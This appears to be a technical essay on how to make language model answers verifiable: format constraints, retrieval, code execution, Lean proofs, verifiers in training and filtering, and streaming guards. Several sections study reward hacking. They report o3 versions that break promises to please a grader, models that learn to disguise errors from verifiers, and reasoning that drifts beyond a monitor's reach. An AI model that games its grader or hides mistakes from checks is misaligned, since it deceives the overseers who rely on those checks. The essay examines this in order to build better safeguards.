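Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave six open models problems in mathematics, science and logic. Average accuracy was 61.5% when the models answered freely, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a program also blocked forbidden tokens. Most of the loss in accuracy came from asking for the format. Enforcement raised the share of validly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not make the answers more accurate. Formatted answers were usually shorter than free ones, and right answers became wrong most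 often where the length changed most.

Three newer commercial models lost little or nothing when asked to answer in a particular format. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59 percentage points in mathematics when a program enforced XML, another common format. It filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which is valid XML but doesn't answer the question.

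In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argued that blocking tokens does no harm if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning stay the same. They prove that, whenever the right answer fits the format,

chance of the right answer with blocking = chance without it / (Z₁ × Z₂ × …)

Each Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step of the right answer. Z can't exceed 1, so dividing by it can only raise the chance of the right answer or leave it the same. In the pharmacy example, the chance of "No." rises from 0.36 to 0.36 / (0.9 × 0.9), or about 0.44.

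The proof is correct, but it assumes that "No." is the only right answer, so losing "Yes, if your doctor has agreed" doesn't count as a harm. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if a program can't extract it from the text, while Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers in the wrong format. This difference in scoring probably explains part of their disagreement over whether blocking slightly helps or slightly hurts. Both groups found that the prompt matters more.

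Restrictions can also rule out impossible answers. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the model takes the last letter of each of four names and joins them. Allowing only four-letter answers, while leaving the reasoning unchanged, raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and from 86.8% to 89.9% for Qwen3.5-9B, though it doesn't rule out wrong four-letter answers. Restricting the reasoning itself helped less reliably. Making models begin with "Let's think step by step" usually improved accuracy, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on the 2026 AIME by 6.6%. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns of "wrong answer, valid schema", where a wrong answer fits the required format, and adds that rigid formats can take up much of the capacity of models with fewer than 3 billion parameters.

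A good compromise is to let the model reason freely and format only the final answer. When Lee and colleagues let models answer freely and then had them rewrite the answer in the required format, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in two. This roughly doubles the number of tokens, so a 500-token answer would take about 7.5 seconds longer at 15 milliseconds per token. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a single-pass version, which starts blocking tokens that would break the format only once the reasoning ends. It added fewer than 15 tokens, or about 0.2 seconds. Working out which tokens the format allows also takes some computation at every step, and more for complicated formats.

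### Answering only from sources

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and gives the model the best passages along with the question. The developer tells the model to answer from those passages but normally doesn't block any tokens, so the model can still add something it learned in training.

Legal publishers have sold tools of this kind for years. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested leading ones from companies such as LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. In those tests, the tools produced hallucinated content more than 17% of the time, according to *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026). The models behind these products have improved since, so the figure is a poor guide to their current error rate, but they can still fail in the same ways.

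As with fact-checkers, the search may return the wrong passage, or the model may misread the right one. For example, a model could cite the NHS page on warfarin and write that four paracetamol tablets in one day will slow clotting, when the warning is about taking more than four a day for more than a few days. *Hallucination-Free?* therefore separates correctness from groundedness, which is whether the sources support the answer. A grounded answer can still be wrong if its source is wrong.

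Documents can also make a model answer too readily. In the TruthRL experiments, the untrained Llama model wrote "I don't know" less often when it had documents, and it gave slightly more wrong answers as well as more right ones. The documents seem to have prompted the model to answer even when they did not help.

A developer can enforce the rule by blocking every token that doesn't continue a passage in the sources, so the model can only quote. This prevents invented wording, but the model can still quote a passage about a different medicine or stop before an important exception. It also can't combine two passages in its own words, which many questions require.

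The search happens before the model starts to answer, so all of it counts towards the time to first token. The model then has to process the passages. If it needs a second search, it must write a new query and wait again. Each extra round adds about a second if the query is 30 tokens at 15 milliseconds per token and the search takes half a second.

### Leaving calculations to a program

A model can make arithmetic mistakes because it predicts the digits of a result the way it predicts any other text. A developer can require it to write a short program, run it and use the output. To count the tablets in 1,284 boxes of 28, the model writes `1284 * 28`, and the computer returns 35,952 every time.

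Having code do the computation would remove arithmetic errors, which are common in small models. One small model that Kim and colleagues trained on final answers alone still got about a third of its arithmetic wrong. Code would also suit the task of joining the last letters of names. The models Nguyen and colleagues tested often failed at this task, but one line of code does it without error as long as the model copies the names correctly.

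Running the program doesn't check whether the model chose the right calculation. Suppose 16 of the boxes in the question are damaged. The correct calculation is then (1,284 − 16) × 28, or 35,504 tablets. If the model's program doesn't subtract the damaged boxes, it still runs normally and returns 35,952. That answer may look more reliable because a computer produced it. Publishing the program with the answer helps readers who can follow code, since a one-line calculation is easier to check than a page of working.

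Simple programs add little time. Writing 60 tokens of code takes 0.9 seconds at 15 milliseconds per token, and the multiplication is practically instant. The system may also need time to start a secure environment for running the code. Using code can save time if it replaces several hundred tokens of written working. Programs that search through many possibilities can run for hours, and there is no general way to determine in advance whether a program will finish, so developers set a time limit.

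### Proofs that a computer can check

A computer can check a whole argument if it is written in a formal language, whereas running a program confirms only one calculation. Lean, the best-known formal language among mathematicians who work with AI, requires a precise statement of the theorem and a proof built from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. A small program called the kernel then checks the proof.

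On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that multiplying two very large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 operations. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The written proof is 111 pages long, and the Lean version has 257,771 lines. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean version for *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), and it passed two separate checking programs. Using two programs guards against a fault in either one, which is sensible because Lean itself has had a bug that could have let a false proof through.

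Readers who trust the checkers can skip the 257,771 lines, but they still need to read the formal statement, which Maier describes as short and readable. It allows addition, subtraction and multiplication but not division, which the written theorem allows. This difference matters little for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that removing division does not change it over infinite number systems. The written paper also gives a minimum number of multiplications and divisions for each grid size, n^(9/4)/2, which the Lean proof does not cover.

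Formal proof gives much stronger assurance than a language model's review, but the clearest recent comparison is only weak evidence of this. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, but the error was in one paper, and the other two depended on that paper. Since about 55% of the papers had no Lean code, a single error would probably have been in one of them even if Lean made no difference.

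### When the formal statement differs from the question

Lean checks the statement it receives, which may not be what the user meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as an interval with both ends included, reaches a highest value. The theorem holds only if the set contains at least one point. If the model omits that condition, the statement is false and Lean will reject any attempted proof, so the user loses time but does not get a false result.

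Changing the order of two phrases is more dangerous. It can turn the real theorem, "some point is at least as high as every other", into "for every point, some point is at least as high", which is trivial because each point is as high as itself. Lean would accept a proof of the trivial version, and a careless reader might think it had confirmed the real one.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a misleading Lean version of Goldbach's conjecture. The conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 6 − 20 equals 0. The altered statement in effect requires two primes whose sum minus the target is zero, instead of two primes whose sum equals the target. The primes 3 and 3 therefore work for 20, and for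 every other even target from 6 upwards. The proof passed all six kernel checks. Trying the statement on the number 20 was enough to expose the problem, so testing small cases is an easy precaution.

Models make similar mistakes by accident. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked models to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. An agent based on GPT-5.2 wrote valid Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but two model judges accepted only 57.7% of all 227 translations as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed errors in 54 of the 67 valid translations that the judges had rejected.

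In one translation, the original theorem was about a set of square matrices that contains every product and inverse of its members. Lean's mathematics library treats the zero matrix as the "inverse" of any matrix that has none, so the set containing only the zero matrix met the translated conditions, even though the theorem's conclusion is false for it. One of the three human reviewers still gave this translation 10 out of 10.

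Feedback from Lean increased both the number of valid statements the judges accepted and the number they rejected. Without tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 valid statements, and the judges rejected nine. With access to Lean's error messages, it wrote 203, and they rejected 76. The messages helped the model fix its code but gave it no information about whether it had kept the original meaning.

Newer models do far better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced translations that GPT-5.2 accepted for 83% of the statements. Two AI models later reviewed the 54 valid translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected and found real errors in only four. Zhang and colleagues did not check the accepted translations, and Opus was one of the reviewers, so the true error rate is unknown. Translation of textbook mathematics has clearly improved, but textbook statements are much more precise than most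 questions people ask a chatbot.

Even when a Lean statement faithfully expresses a theorem, proving it in Lean doesn't confirm the accompanying written proof. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) points out that Lean accepts any valid proof of a statement, and shows one that replaces all of Euclid's steps with an argument from symmetry. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not match its written proof. Such a mismatch matters to someone who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse part of it, but someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof if its statement is right.

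Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. An automatic translator therefore can't be perfect for all texts, though an author can still explain what a particular sentence means.

### The cost of a formal proof

Formal proof takes far longer than the other restrictions. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), researchers gave five models 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Each attempt had a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and the answer had to be written in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, in 15 and 16 hours, for $218 and $247. The other models solved none. These times include both finding the proof and formalising it. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in the company's October release used about as much computation as three hours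 of ChatGPT Pro thinking, but the problems and the model were different.

Formalising a short written proof can be a large project. Epoch AI gives the example of an 18-page proof that became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on an advanced result missing from Lean's library. Easier theorems need much less. At 15 milliseconds per token, a model can write a 2,000-token Lean proof in 30 seconds if its first attempt succeeds. Thirty seconds is a long wait in a conversation but a short one for a result that other people will build on.

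### Questions that cannot be formalised

Formal proof can't establish facts about the world. A proof that someone on warfarin should avoid ibuprofen would need a premise such as "ibuprofen increases the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin", plus a rule about how much risk is acceptable. Lean can check that the advice follows from the premise and the rule. But the premise has to come from medical studies and the rule from the patient and doctor. If either is wrong, the advice may be bad even though Lean accepts the proof.

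The same applies to most legal questions, since no calculation can determine whether a tenant's notice was "reasonable" or a witness was telling the truth. Predictions depend on evidence, and what someone should do depends on what they want. Like a fact-checker, a proof checker doesn't detect when an answer leaves out a warning.

Many practical questions require both a calculation and a judgment about evidence. For example, a program can calculate how much inheritance tax someone owes using tax rules from an official source, but whether their mother gave them the house or only let them live there has to be judged from evidence. If the system returns only an exact figure, the user can't see this uncertainty. It would be more useful to show the figure with the assumption about the house, so that the user can correct it.

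## Is a verifier better used for training, for filtering or for both?

Calculation and formal proof can settle few everyday questions, so developers mostly depend on verifiers that sometimes make mistakes. They can use a verifier's scores as rewards in training or to choose which finished answers users see. Training costs less per question than filtering once enough people use the model, but it gives the model far more opportunity to exploit the verifier's mistakes. Using one verifier for both tends to improve answers by less than the sum of the separate gains, because training removes many of the errors that the filter would have caught.

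### When training becomes the cheaper option

Filtering takes extra computation on every question, while developers pay for most of the training once. Let A be the computation for training, f the extra computation per question for filtering, and g the extra computation per question after training, since trained models often write longer answers. After Q questions, the totals are

filtering = Q × f

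training = A + Q × g

and they are equal when

Q = A / (f − g)

One unit here is the computation needed to write one ordinary answer. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 questions, goes through them three times and has the model write eight answers each time. That makes 240,000 answers, and adjusting the parameters might bring the total to 400,000 units. Best-of-16 needs 15 extra answers and 16 checks per question. If a check takes a tenth of a unit, filtering adds f = 16.6 units per question. If training makes answers 60% longer, it adds g = 0.6 units per question. Training then uses less computation overall after 400,000 / (16.6 − 0.6) = 25,000 questions.

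Withholding needs only one check per question, so f is 0.1. The trained model then uses more compute on every question and never makes up for the compute used to train it. Even if training did not lengthen the answers, the model would need to answer four million questions to save as much compute as its training used.

The largest training runs save compute over filtering only after the model has answered far more questions. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) cites Beam, a Reflection AI model whose reinforcement learning used more than 100 million sampled attempts. If we count only the sampling and treat each attempt as one ordinary answer, Beam's training would break even with best-of-16 after about six million questions. A popular chatbot would soon answer that many, but a hospital might replace the model behind its internal tool first. Beam's training also taught it many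 skills at once, so it would be unfair to attribute all of the compute to making its answers more trustworthy.

The formula compares costs and assumes that both methods reach the same accuracy. They often don't, partly because they change the model's answers by very different amounts.

### How far each method can move a model

Best-of-N chooses among answers that the model already writes, so it can't make any answer more than N times as likely. If an answer scores higher than a fraction u of the model's answers to that question, best-of-N multiplies its probability by

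N × u^(N − 1)

With N = 16, the highest-scoring answers become 16 times as likely, and an answer in the middle of the ranking becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

Researchers measure the overall change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For each answer the new system gives, they take the natural logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and then average the results. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this formula for best-of-N:

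KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The result is 1.84 nats for 16 answers, 3.17 for 64 and about 10 for 60,000. The formula is exact if no two answers get the same score. Ties make the change smaller, so the formula gives the largest change that best-of-N can make.

Suppose a verifier always gives its top score to answers that cite an official-looking but invented guideline, and the model writes such an answer once in 10,000 attempts. With best-of-16 filtering, users would see one on at most 0.16% of questions. Reinforcement learning would reward these answers each time they appeared, and the model might eventually cite an invented guideline in almost every answer. Going from one in 10,000 to every answer is a KL divergence of ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. Best-of-N would need at least about 27,000 answers per question to allow a change that large.

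Training has no such built-in limit. Developers can add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but some set this penalty to zero, as *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* does in its training runs.

The limit on best-of-N applies to improvements as well. If the model finds the right answer once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-16 will show it on at most 0.16% of occasions, even with a perfect verifier. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a general version for answers whose quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A method that changes the model by K nats can raise average quality by at most

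σ × √(2K)

For best-of-16, that is 1.92σ. To make rare good answers common, a developer has to train the model, which may also make rare bad answers common.

Training can also change how the model writes. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proves that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards permits unlimited drift towards strange or seemingly meaningless language in the written reasoning, while training on example answers does not. In Koller's experiments, the drift appeared on new kinds of task that the original model could not do. Koller also proves that developers can't limit the drift without also limiting the reward the model can earn. This fits DeepSeek's experience with R1, where a reward for staying in one language slightly lowered performance. A verifier that reads the reasoning could therefore become less useful after training, even if training never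 taught the model to deceive it.

### What happens when a model pursues an imperfect score

Gao and colleagues ran the classic test of filtering and training with the same verifier. They used a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they took the "true" scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of from people. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90,000 of the comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers for a smaller reward model's scores, either by filtering with best-of-N or by training with reinforcement learning.

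With both methods, the true score first rose and then fell, although the small reward model's score kept improving. Writing d for the square root of the KL, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the true scores well:

best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α reflects how quickly the true score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly it later falls. Both depend on the method and the reward model, and β was smaller for larger reward models.

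If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-N, the true score peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. Best-of-16 gets 79% of the improvement available at that peak. With a verifier like this, a developer who samples 16 answers is unlikely to go past the peak.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N did for the same improvement. It also moved the model further before the true score fell. When they compared the methods by the small reward model's score, the two looked similar, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true score. So training doesn't necessarily do worse because it moves the model further. Some of that movement may be changes in wording that make answers neither better nor worse, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different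 methods. The limit on how far best-of-N can move the model is still a useful guarantee, because it holds however bad the verifier is.

Part of the gap between the two scores is due to chance. If a verifier's random errors vary as much as the true quality of the answers, half of any rise in its score is real and half comes from picking answers it overrated. This alone would slow the improvement but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the verifier was trained on. For example, if longer answers were nearly always better in its training data, the verifier would keep rewarding length after it stopped helping.

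Fresh data can delay the fall. If developers train in k rounds and update the reward model before each one, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts that the final true score rises by

β × d × ln k

under simplifying assumptions. Five rounds would add 1.61 × β × d. The updates reduce the damage from unfamiliar answers but do nothing about the part that is due to luck.

Aouad and colleagues asked how much comparison data a reward model needs. Their limit is

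improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. The second limit exists because M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and contain no information about the others. Even with p = 1, increasing M from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the limit only from 4.2σ to 5.2σ. Best-of-16 can't reach either figure, so in this simplified model extra data matters mostly for methods that change the language model a lot.

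They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the human judges and smaller ones, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, as verifiers. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, both for best-of-N and for a method that shifts probability towards high-scoring answers. The experiments used preferences, so they do not show how fast a model learns to fool a fact-checker or a set of unit tests.

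Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. Some methods train the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the decline in answer quality follows the same formula for these methods as for reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

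### Models that learn what the grader wants

Gao and colleagues tested models that were too weak to plan around a verifier, and cautioned that their formulas might fail for stronger ones. A strong model could learn a general rule, such as "find out what the grader rewards and do that". As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model behaves the same as one that shares the developer's aims.

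In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that had no safety training. One copy of each version learned from invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and another learned from documents that swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

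A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the grader's influence grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On 14 coding tests involving harmless questions of style, the late versions also sided with the grader more than the early ones did. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, changed comparatively little.

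The result concerns unfinished versions of o3, which was trained further before release, and it may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. That was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, so it mainly shows that reinforcement learning does not always have this effect.

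The difference may be due to how varied the training was. In a toy model from *Physics of RL*, more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and with enough variety it becomes dominant even if it starts out very rare.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training updates. If these are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has up to 1,000 updates in which to grow. If they are spread over 1,000 kinds, it has at most ten. But a strategy of working out what the grader rewards can help in all 10,000 updates in both cases. Lambert estimates that current large runs use about a million training environments. Testing whether variety favors the general strategy in real runs requires measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues,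 introduces a mathematical framework for doing so.

Varied training also helps a model reason well about subjects it has not practised, and developers would lose that benefit by giving it up. The choice of verifier matters more than the variety of training. If developers use the same verifier for medicine, law and mathematics, a trick that gets bad answers past it will probably work in all three. Using different verifiers for different subjects should reduce the reward a model gets from any single trick.

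Developers can't rely on finding reward-seeking in a model's written reasoning. In tests designed to bring out this behavior, the two main o3 versions wrote about their grader in 30% to 32% of cases but did what the grader would reward in 39% to 42%.

### Do the two gains add up?

In the earlier example, a model gets 70% of questions right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. After filtering, 87.5% of the accepted answers are right. Suppose training with the same verifier instead raises the model's accuracy to 85%. The gain from also filtering the trained model's answers depends on which errors the training removed.

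Out of 1,000 answers, the untrained model gets 300 wrong. The verifier catches 210 of these and misses 90. Training halves the number of wrong answers to 150. If it removes the same proportion of both kinds, the verifier catches 105 of the remaining errors and misses 45. It therefore still accepts 30% of the wrong answers, and filtering raises precision to 94.4%.

However, the verifier also supplied the reward, and it never penalised the 90 errors it could not detect. Training might therefore remove only detectable errors. The 150 remaining errors would then include all 90 undetectable ones and 60 detectable ones. The verifier would accept the 90, which is 60% of the remaining errors, and precision after filtering would be 89.5%.

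It could be even worse if the model learns to disguise its mistakes. The last row of the table shows the case where every remaining wrong answer passes. The verifier accepts 90% of right answers in all four rows.

| What training does to the errors | Accuracy before the filter | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Precision after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 70% | 30% | 72.0% | 87.5% |
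| Removes half of each kind | 85% | 30% | 81.0% | 94.4% |
| Removes only errors the verifier catches | 85% | 60% | 85.5% | 89.5% |
| Halves the errors and disguises the rest | 85% | 100% | 91.5% | 83.6% |

In the last row, the filter lowers precision because it rejects only right answers. This row also has the highest share of accepted answers, so a developer who judged the training by the verifier's pass rate would choose the worst of the three trained models.

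Even the middle case is somewhat better than filtering alone. Both let 90 wrong answers through, but the trained model gives 765 right answers instead of 630, so it leaves fewer questions unanswered.

The filter is harder to justify after training. On the untrained model it removes 210 wrong answers and 70 right ones, so it is worth using if a wrong answer does more than a third as much harm as a right one does good. If training has removed only detectable errors, the filter removes 60 wrong answers and 85 right ones, so a wrong answer has to do at least 1.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. The filter would still be needed in a pharmacy's chatbot but would make a quiz app worse.

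Independent evidence suggests that the middle row is more realistic than the one above it. Lu and colleagues found that reasoning training left models more likely to accept their own wrong answers. But their verifiers were the trained models themselves, so the study did not directly test a separate verifier that had also served as the reward.

### Systems that use one verifier for both

*Inverse Reasoning Models* comes close to a direct comparison. It used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four given numbers to reach a target, and Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that had already learned from final answers until it stopped improving. The experiment added a second model that takes a question and an answer and writes the reasoning that might have led to that answer.

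For training, the backward model receives the correct answers and writes reasoning for them. The program keeps only the reasoning that leads the original model to the right answer, then trains the original model to imitate it. For filtering, the right answer is unknown, so the backward model receives the original model's answer instead. It scores the accompanying reasoning by how likely it is given that answer, so reasoning that fits the answer poorly gets a low score.

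Training on the original set of puzzles, with three quarters of the examples from the backward model, raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 8% to 17%. Over all puzzles, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose only from 57% to 58%. Training had a larger effect on the range of answers, as the share of puzzles with at least one right answer in 32 attempts rose from 88% to 95%.

Filtering did far more to improve the answer a user would see. The test covered 3,483 puzzles for which the untrained model's 32 attempts included both right and wrong answers. Picking at random gave a right answer 56.1% of the time, majority vote 75.3% and the backward model 96.9%. If these puzzles came from the 5,000 in the test set, accuracy over the whole set would have risen from about 59% to about 88%. Stopping at the first answer with a high enough score was nearly as accurate, at 96.2%, and took only about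 four attempts on average.

The advantage mostly disappeared on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The backward model picked a right answer 76.5% of the time and majority vote 75.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The same training mixture lowered accuracy on a single attempt from 82% to 79%. One reason for the difference between the tasks is that a Countdown answer is a full expression, such as (8 − 2) × (3 + 1), which reveals much of the solution, while a GSM8K answer is a single number. Countdown also needs no learned verifier, since a calculator can check any answer exactly. The experiment therefore helps compare the two methods but gives little evidence of how well they would work where checking is hard.

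Nobody tested the backward model as a filter on the newly trained model's answers. Training raised the share of puzzles with at least one right answer among 32, so a perfect filter could have found right answers to more puzzles. But the trained model had learned to write reasoning to which the backward model assigns a high probability, so the backward model may also have scored its wrong answers higher.

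Other training can reduce the number of problems for which a filter has a right answer to choose. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes a model for operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. On hard problems, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy on one attempt from 26.9% to 33.9%, but the share of problems with a right answer among eight attempts fell from 46.2% to 44.1%. A perfect filter choosing among eight attempts would therefore have done slightly better with the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The percentages are consistent with a test of 93 problems, in which case the drop would be two problems. When the developers first trained the model on worked examples, both figures rose, to 35.9% and 51.6%.

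A developer who plans to filter should measure how often at least one of several answers is right, as well as how often a single answer is. In the Countdown experiment, further reinforcement learning on new puzzles gave the best single-attempt accuracy on hard puzzles, at 23%, compared with 19% for imitating the backward model. With 32 attempts, reinforcement learning reached 79% and imitation reached up to 87%. A model also can't learn through reinforcement learning from puzzles it never solves, because every attempt gets the same reward. The backward model produced usable reasoning for 30% of those puzzles.

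DeepSeekMath-V2 is the best-known system that uses a verifier for both training and filtering. Shao and colleagues trained the proof-writing model with the verifier's scores as rewards. For the hardest problems, they then had the finished system check each candidate proof up to 64 times. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam using both methods, so the score doesn't show how much the final checks added. Their main protection against the model learning to satisfy the verifier with flawed proofs was to keep retraining the verifier on new proofs, the remedy that Gao and colleagues' formula supports.

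Filtering can account for most of the gain from a verifier. When Uesato and colleagues tested a step verifier on school mathematics, using it to rank solutions produced nearly all of the improvement in reasoning. Also training the model with that verifier did not reduce reasoning errors further.

Instructions show a similar pattern to verifiers. *Behavioral Traits as Privileged Supervision for Self-Distilled Reasoning* (2026) compared using an instruction to be truthful during training with putting it in the prompt. Average accuracy on three mathematics competitions was 2.0 to 3.3 percentage points higher with training, depending on the size of the model. Adding the instruction to the trained models' prompts lowered the accuracy of the two smaller models on all three competitions and barely changed the largest model's average. This is only an analogy, because an instruction doesn't reject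 answers, but here too, using the same signal twice added little or nothing.

Few studies compare training and filtering at equal computation, and none of those discussed here does. Gao and colleagues matched the two methods by score and by KL, not by computing time. In the Countdown experiment, preparing the training data for new puzzles took 32 attempts at each of 40,000 puzzles, or 1.28 million attempts, while the filter needed about four per question. Training hardly improved single answers in that experiment, so it could not replace the filter however many questions users asked. A fair test would fix the total computation and the number of users' questions in advance, then compare different ways of dividing the computation between training and filtering. The best division would presumably change with the number of questions, as the break-even formula implies.

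### Keeping one check out of training

A developer with two verifiers could use one as the reward in training and the other to check finished answers. In the example, suppose the second verifier is as good as the first and makes its mistakes independently. Because the model wasn't trained with the second verifier, that verifier still accepts only 30% of the trained model's wrong answers, and precision is 94.4% instead of 89.5%.

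If the second verifier is kept for filtering, the model never learns from it. Adding it to the training might raise accuracy above 85%, but both verifiers would then tend to miss the errors that remain. If each accepted 60% of those errors and the developer used one as the filter, training would have to raise accuracy to about 92% to reach the same 94.4%. A second verifier is unlikely to add seven points, so keeping one out of training looks like the better choice for medical or legal advice. A quiz app that shows every answer would benefit from any accuracy gained by training with both.

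The argument does not apply to exact checks. A proof checker or a calculator lets through almost no wrong answers, provided it is given the right statement or calculation, so developers lose nothing by using it for both training and filtering. But deciding whether a Lean statement matches the user's question takes judgement, and developers should avoid using the same judge for both.

A reserved verifier is also useful for measuring progress. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that whether an answer counts as correct depends on the verifier. Programs with fixed rules can reject right answers written in an unexpected form, and superficial features can sway models that act as judges. A rise in accuracy measured by the training verifier may therefore mean that the model has learned to write in the form that verifier accepts. If a different verifier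 shows the same rise, that explanation is less likely.

Keeping a verifier separate from training takes care. A developer who trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one that the reserved verifier scores highest has selected for the verifier's mistakes. This is best-of-20 applied to whole models, so the damage is limited, but it grows if the developer repeats the process for every release. Højmark and colleagues' experiment suggests another way the separation can fail. Their models changed their behaviour after reading documents about a grader, without receiving any reward from it. Publishing a detailed description of a reserved check could have a similar effect if the text ends up in a later model's training data.

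A verifier kept out of training may still make the same mistakes as the one used in training. The judges in Iyengar's tests often accepted the same wrong answers, though none of them had trained the model. A second language model built from similar data may miss the same errors as the first. A check that draws on other information, such as a search of medical guidelines, has a better chance of catching them. It is also slower, so a developer may have to save it for filtering, since running a document search on hundreds of thousands of training answers would take a long time.

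The developer can find out whether the reserved check still works by having experts mark a sample of the answers it accepts. If they mark 300 answers and find a precision of 89.5%, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, which is barely small enough to distinguish 89.5% from 94.4%. The experts need to mark a new sample after each round of training, because an estimate based on the old model's errors is a poor guide to the new model's.

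## Can an answer be checked while it is being written without slowing it?

A program can check an answer while the model writes it with almost no delay, as long as each check takes less time than the model needs to write the next piece. Researchers have mostly tested such checks on harmful content, where they now work fairly well. They are much worse at catching factual errors.

### Three ways to time the checks

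*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares three schedules for running a guard, a model that checks a chatbot's answers for harmful content. The 4-billion-parameter guard reads the question and the answer so far, then labels the answer "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe".

The system can hold back the whole answer and check it once at the end. It can pause the model after every sentence until the guard has finished. Or it can let the model write the next sentence while the guard checks the last one, and show each sentence as soon as it passes. If N is the number of tokens, M the number of sentences, v the writing speed and D the time for one check, these schedules add the following time to the answer:

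holding back: D

pausing: M × D

overlapping: (M − 1) × Δ + D, where Δ = max(0, D − N / (M × v))

The model takes N / (M × v) to write an average sentence, so Δ is the part of each check that does not overlap with the writing. The last check always adds its full time because the model has nothing left to write.

In the tests, an average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and a check took 36 milliseconds. At 80 tokens per second, the model takes 125 milliseconds to write a ten-token chunk, so the guard finishes checking each chunk long before the next one is ready. A user who gets the answer in chunks sees the first text after about 0.16 seconds. If the system holds back the whole answer, which takes 2 seconds to write, the user sees nothing for about 2.04 seconds. Both figures leave out the time the model takes to process the question.

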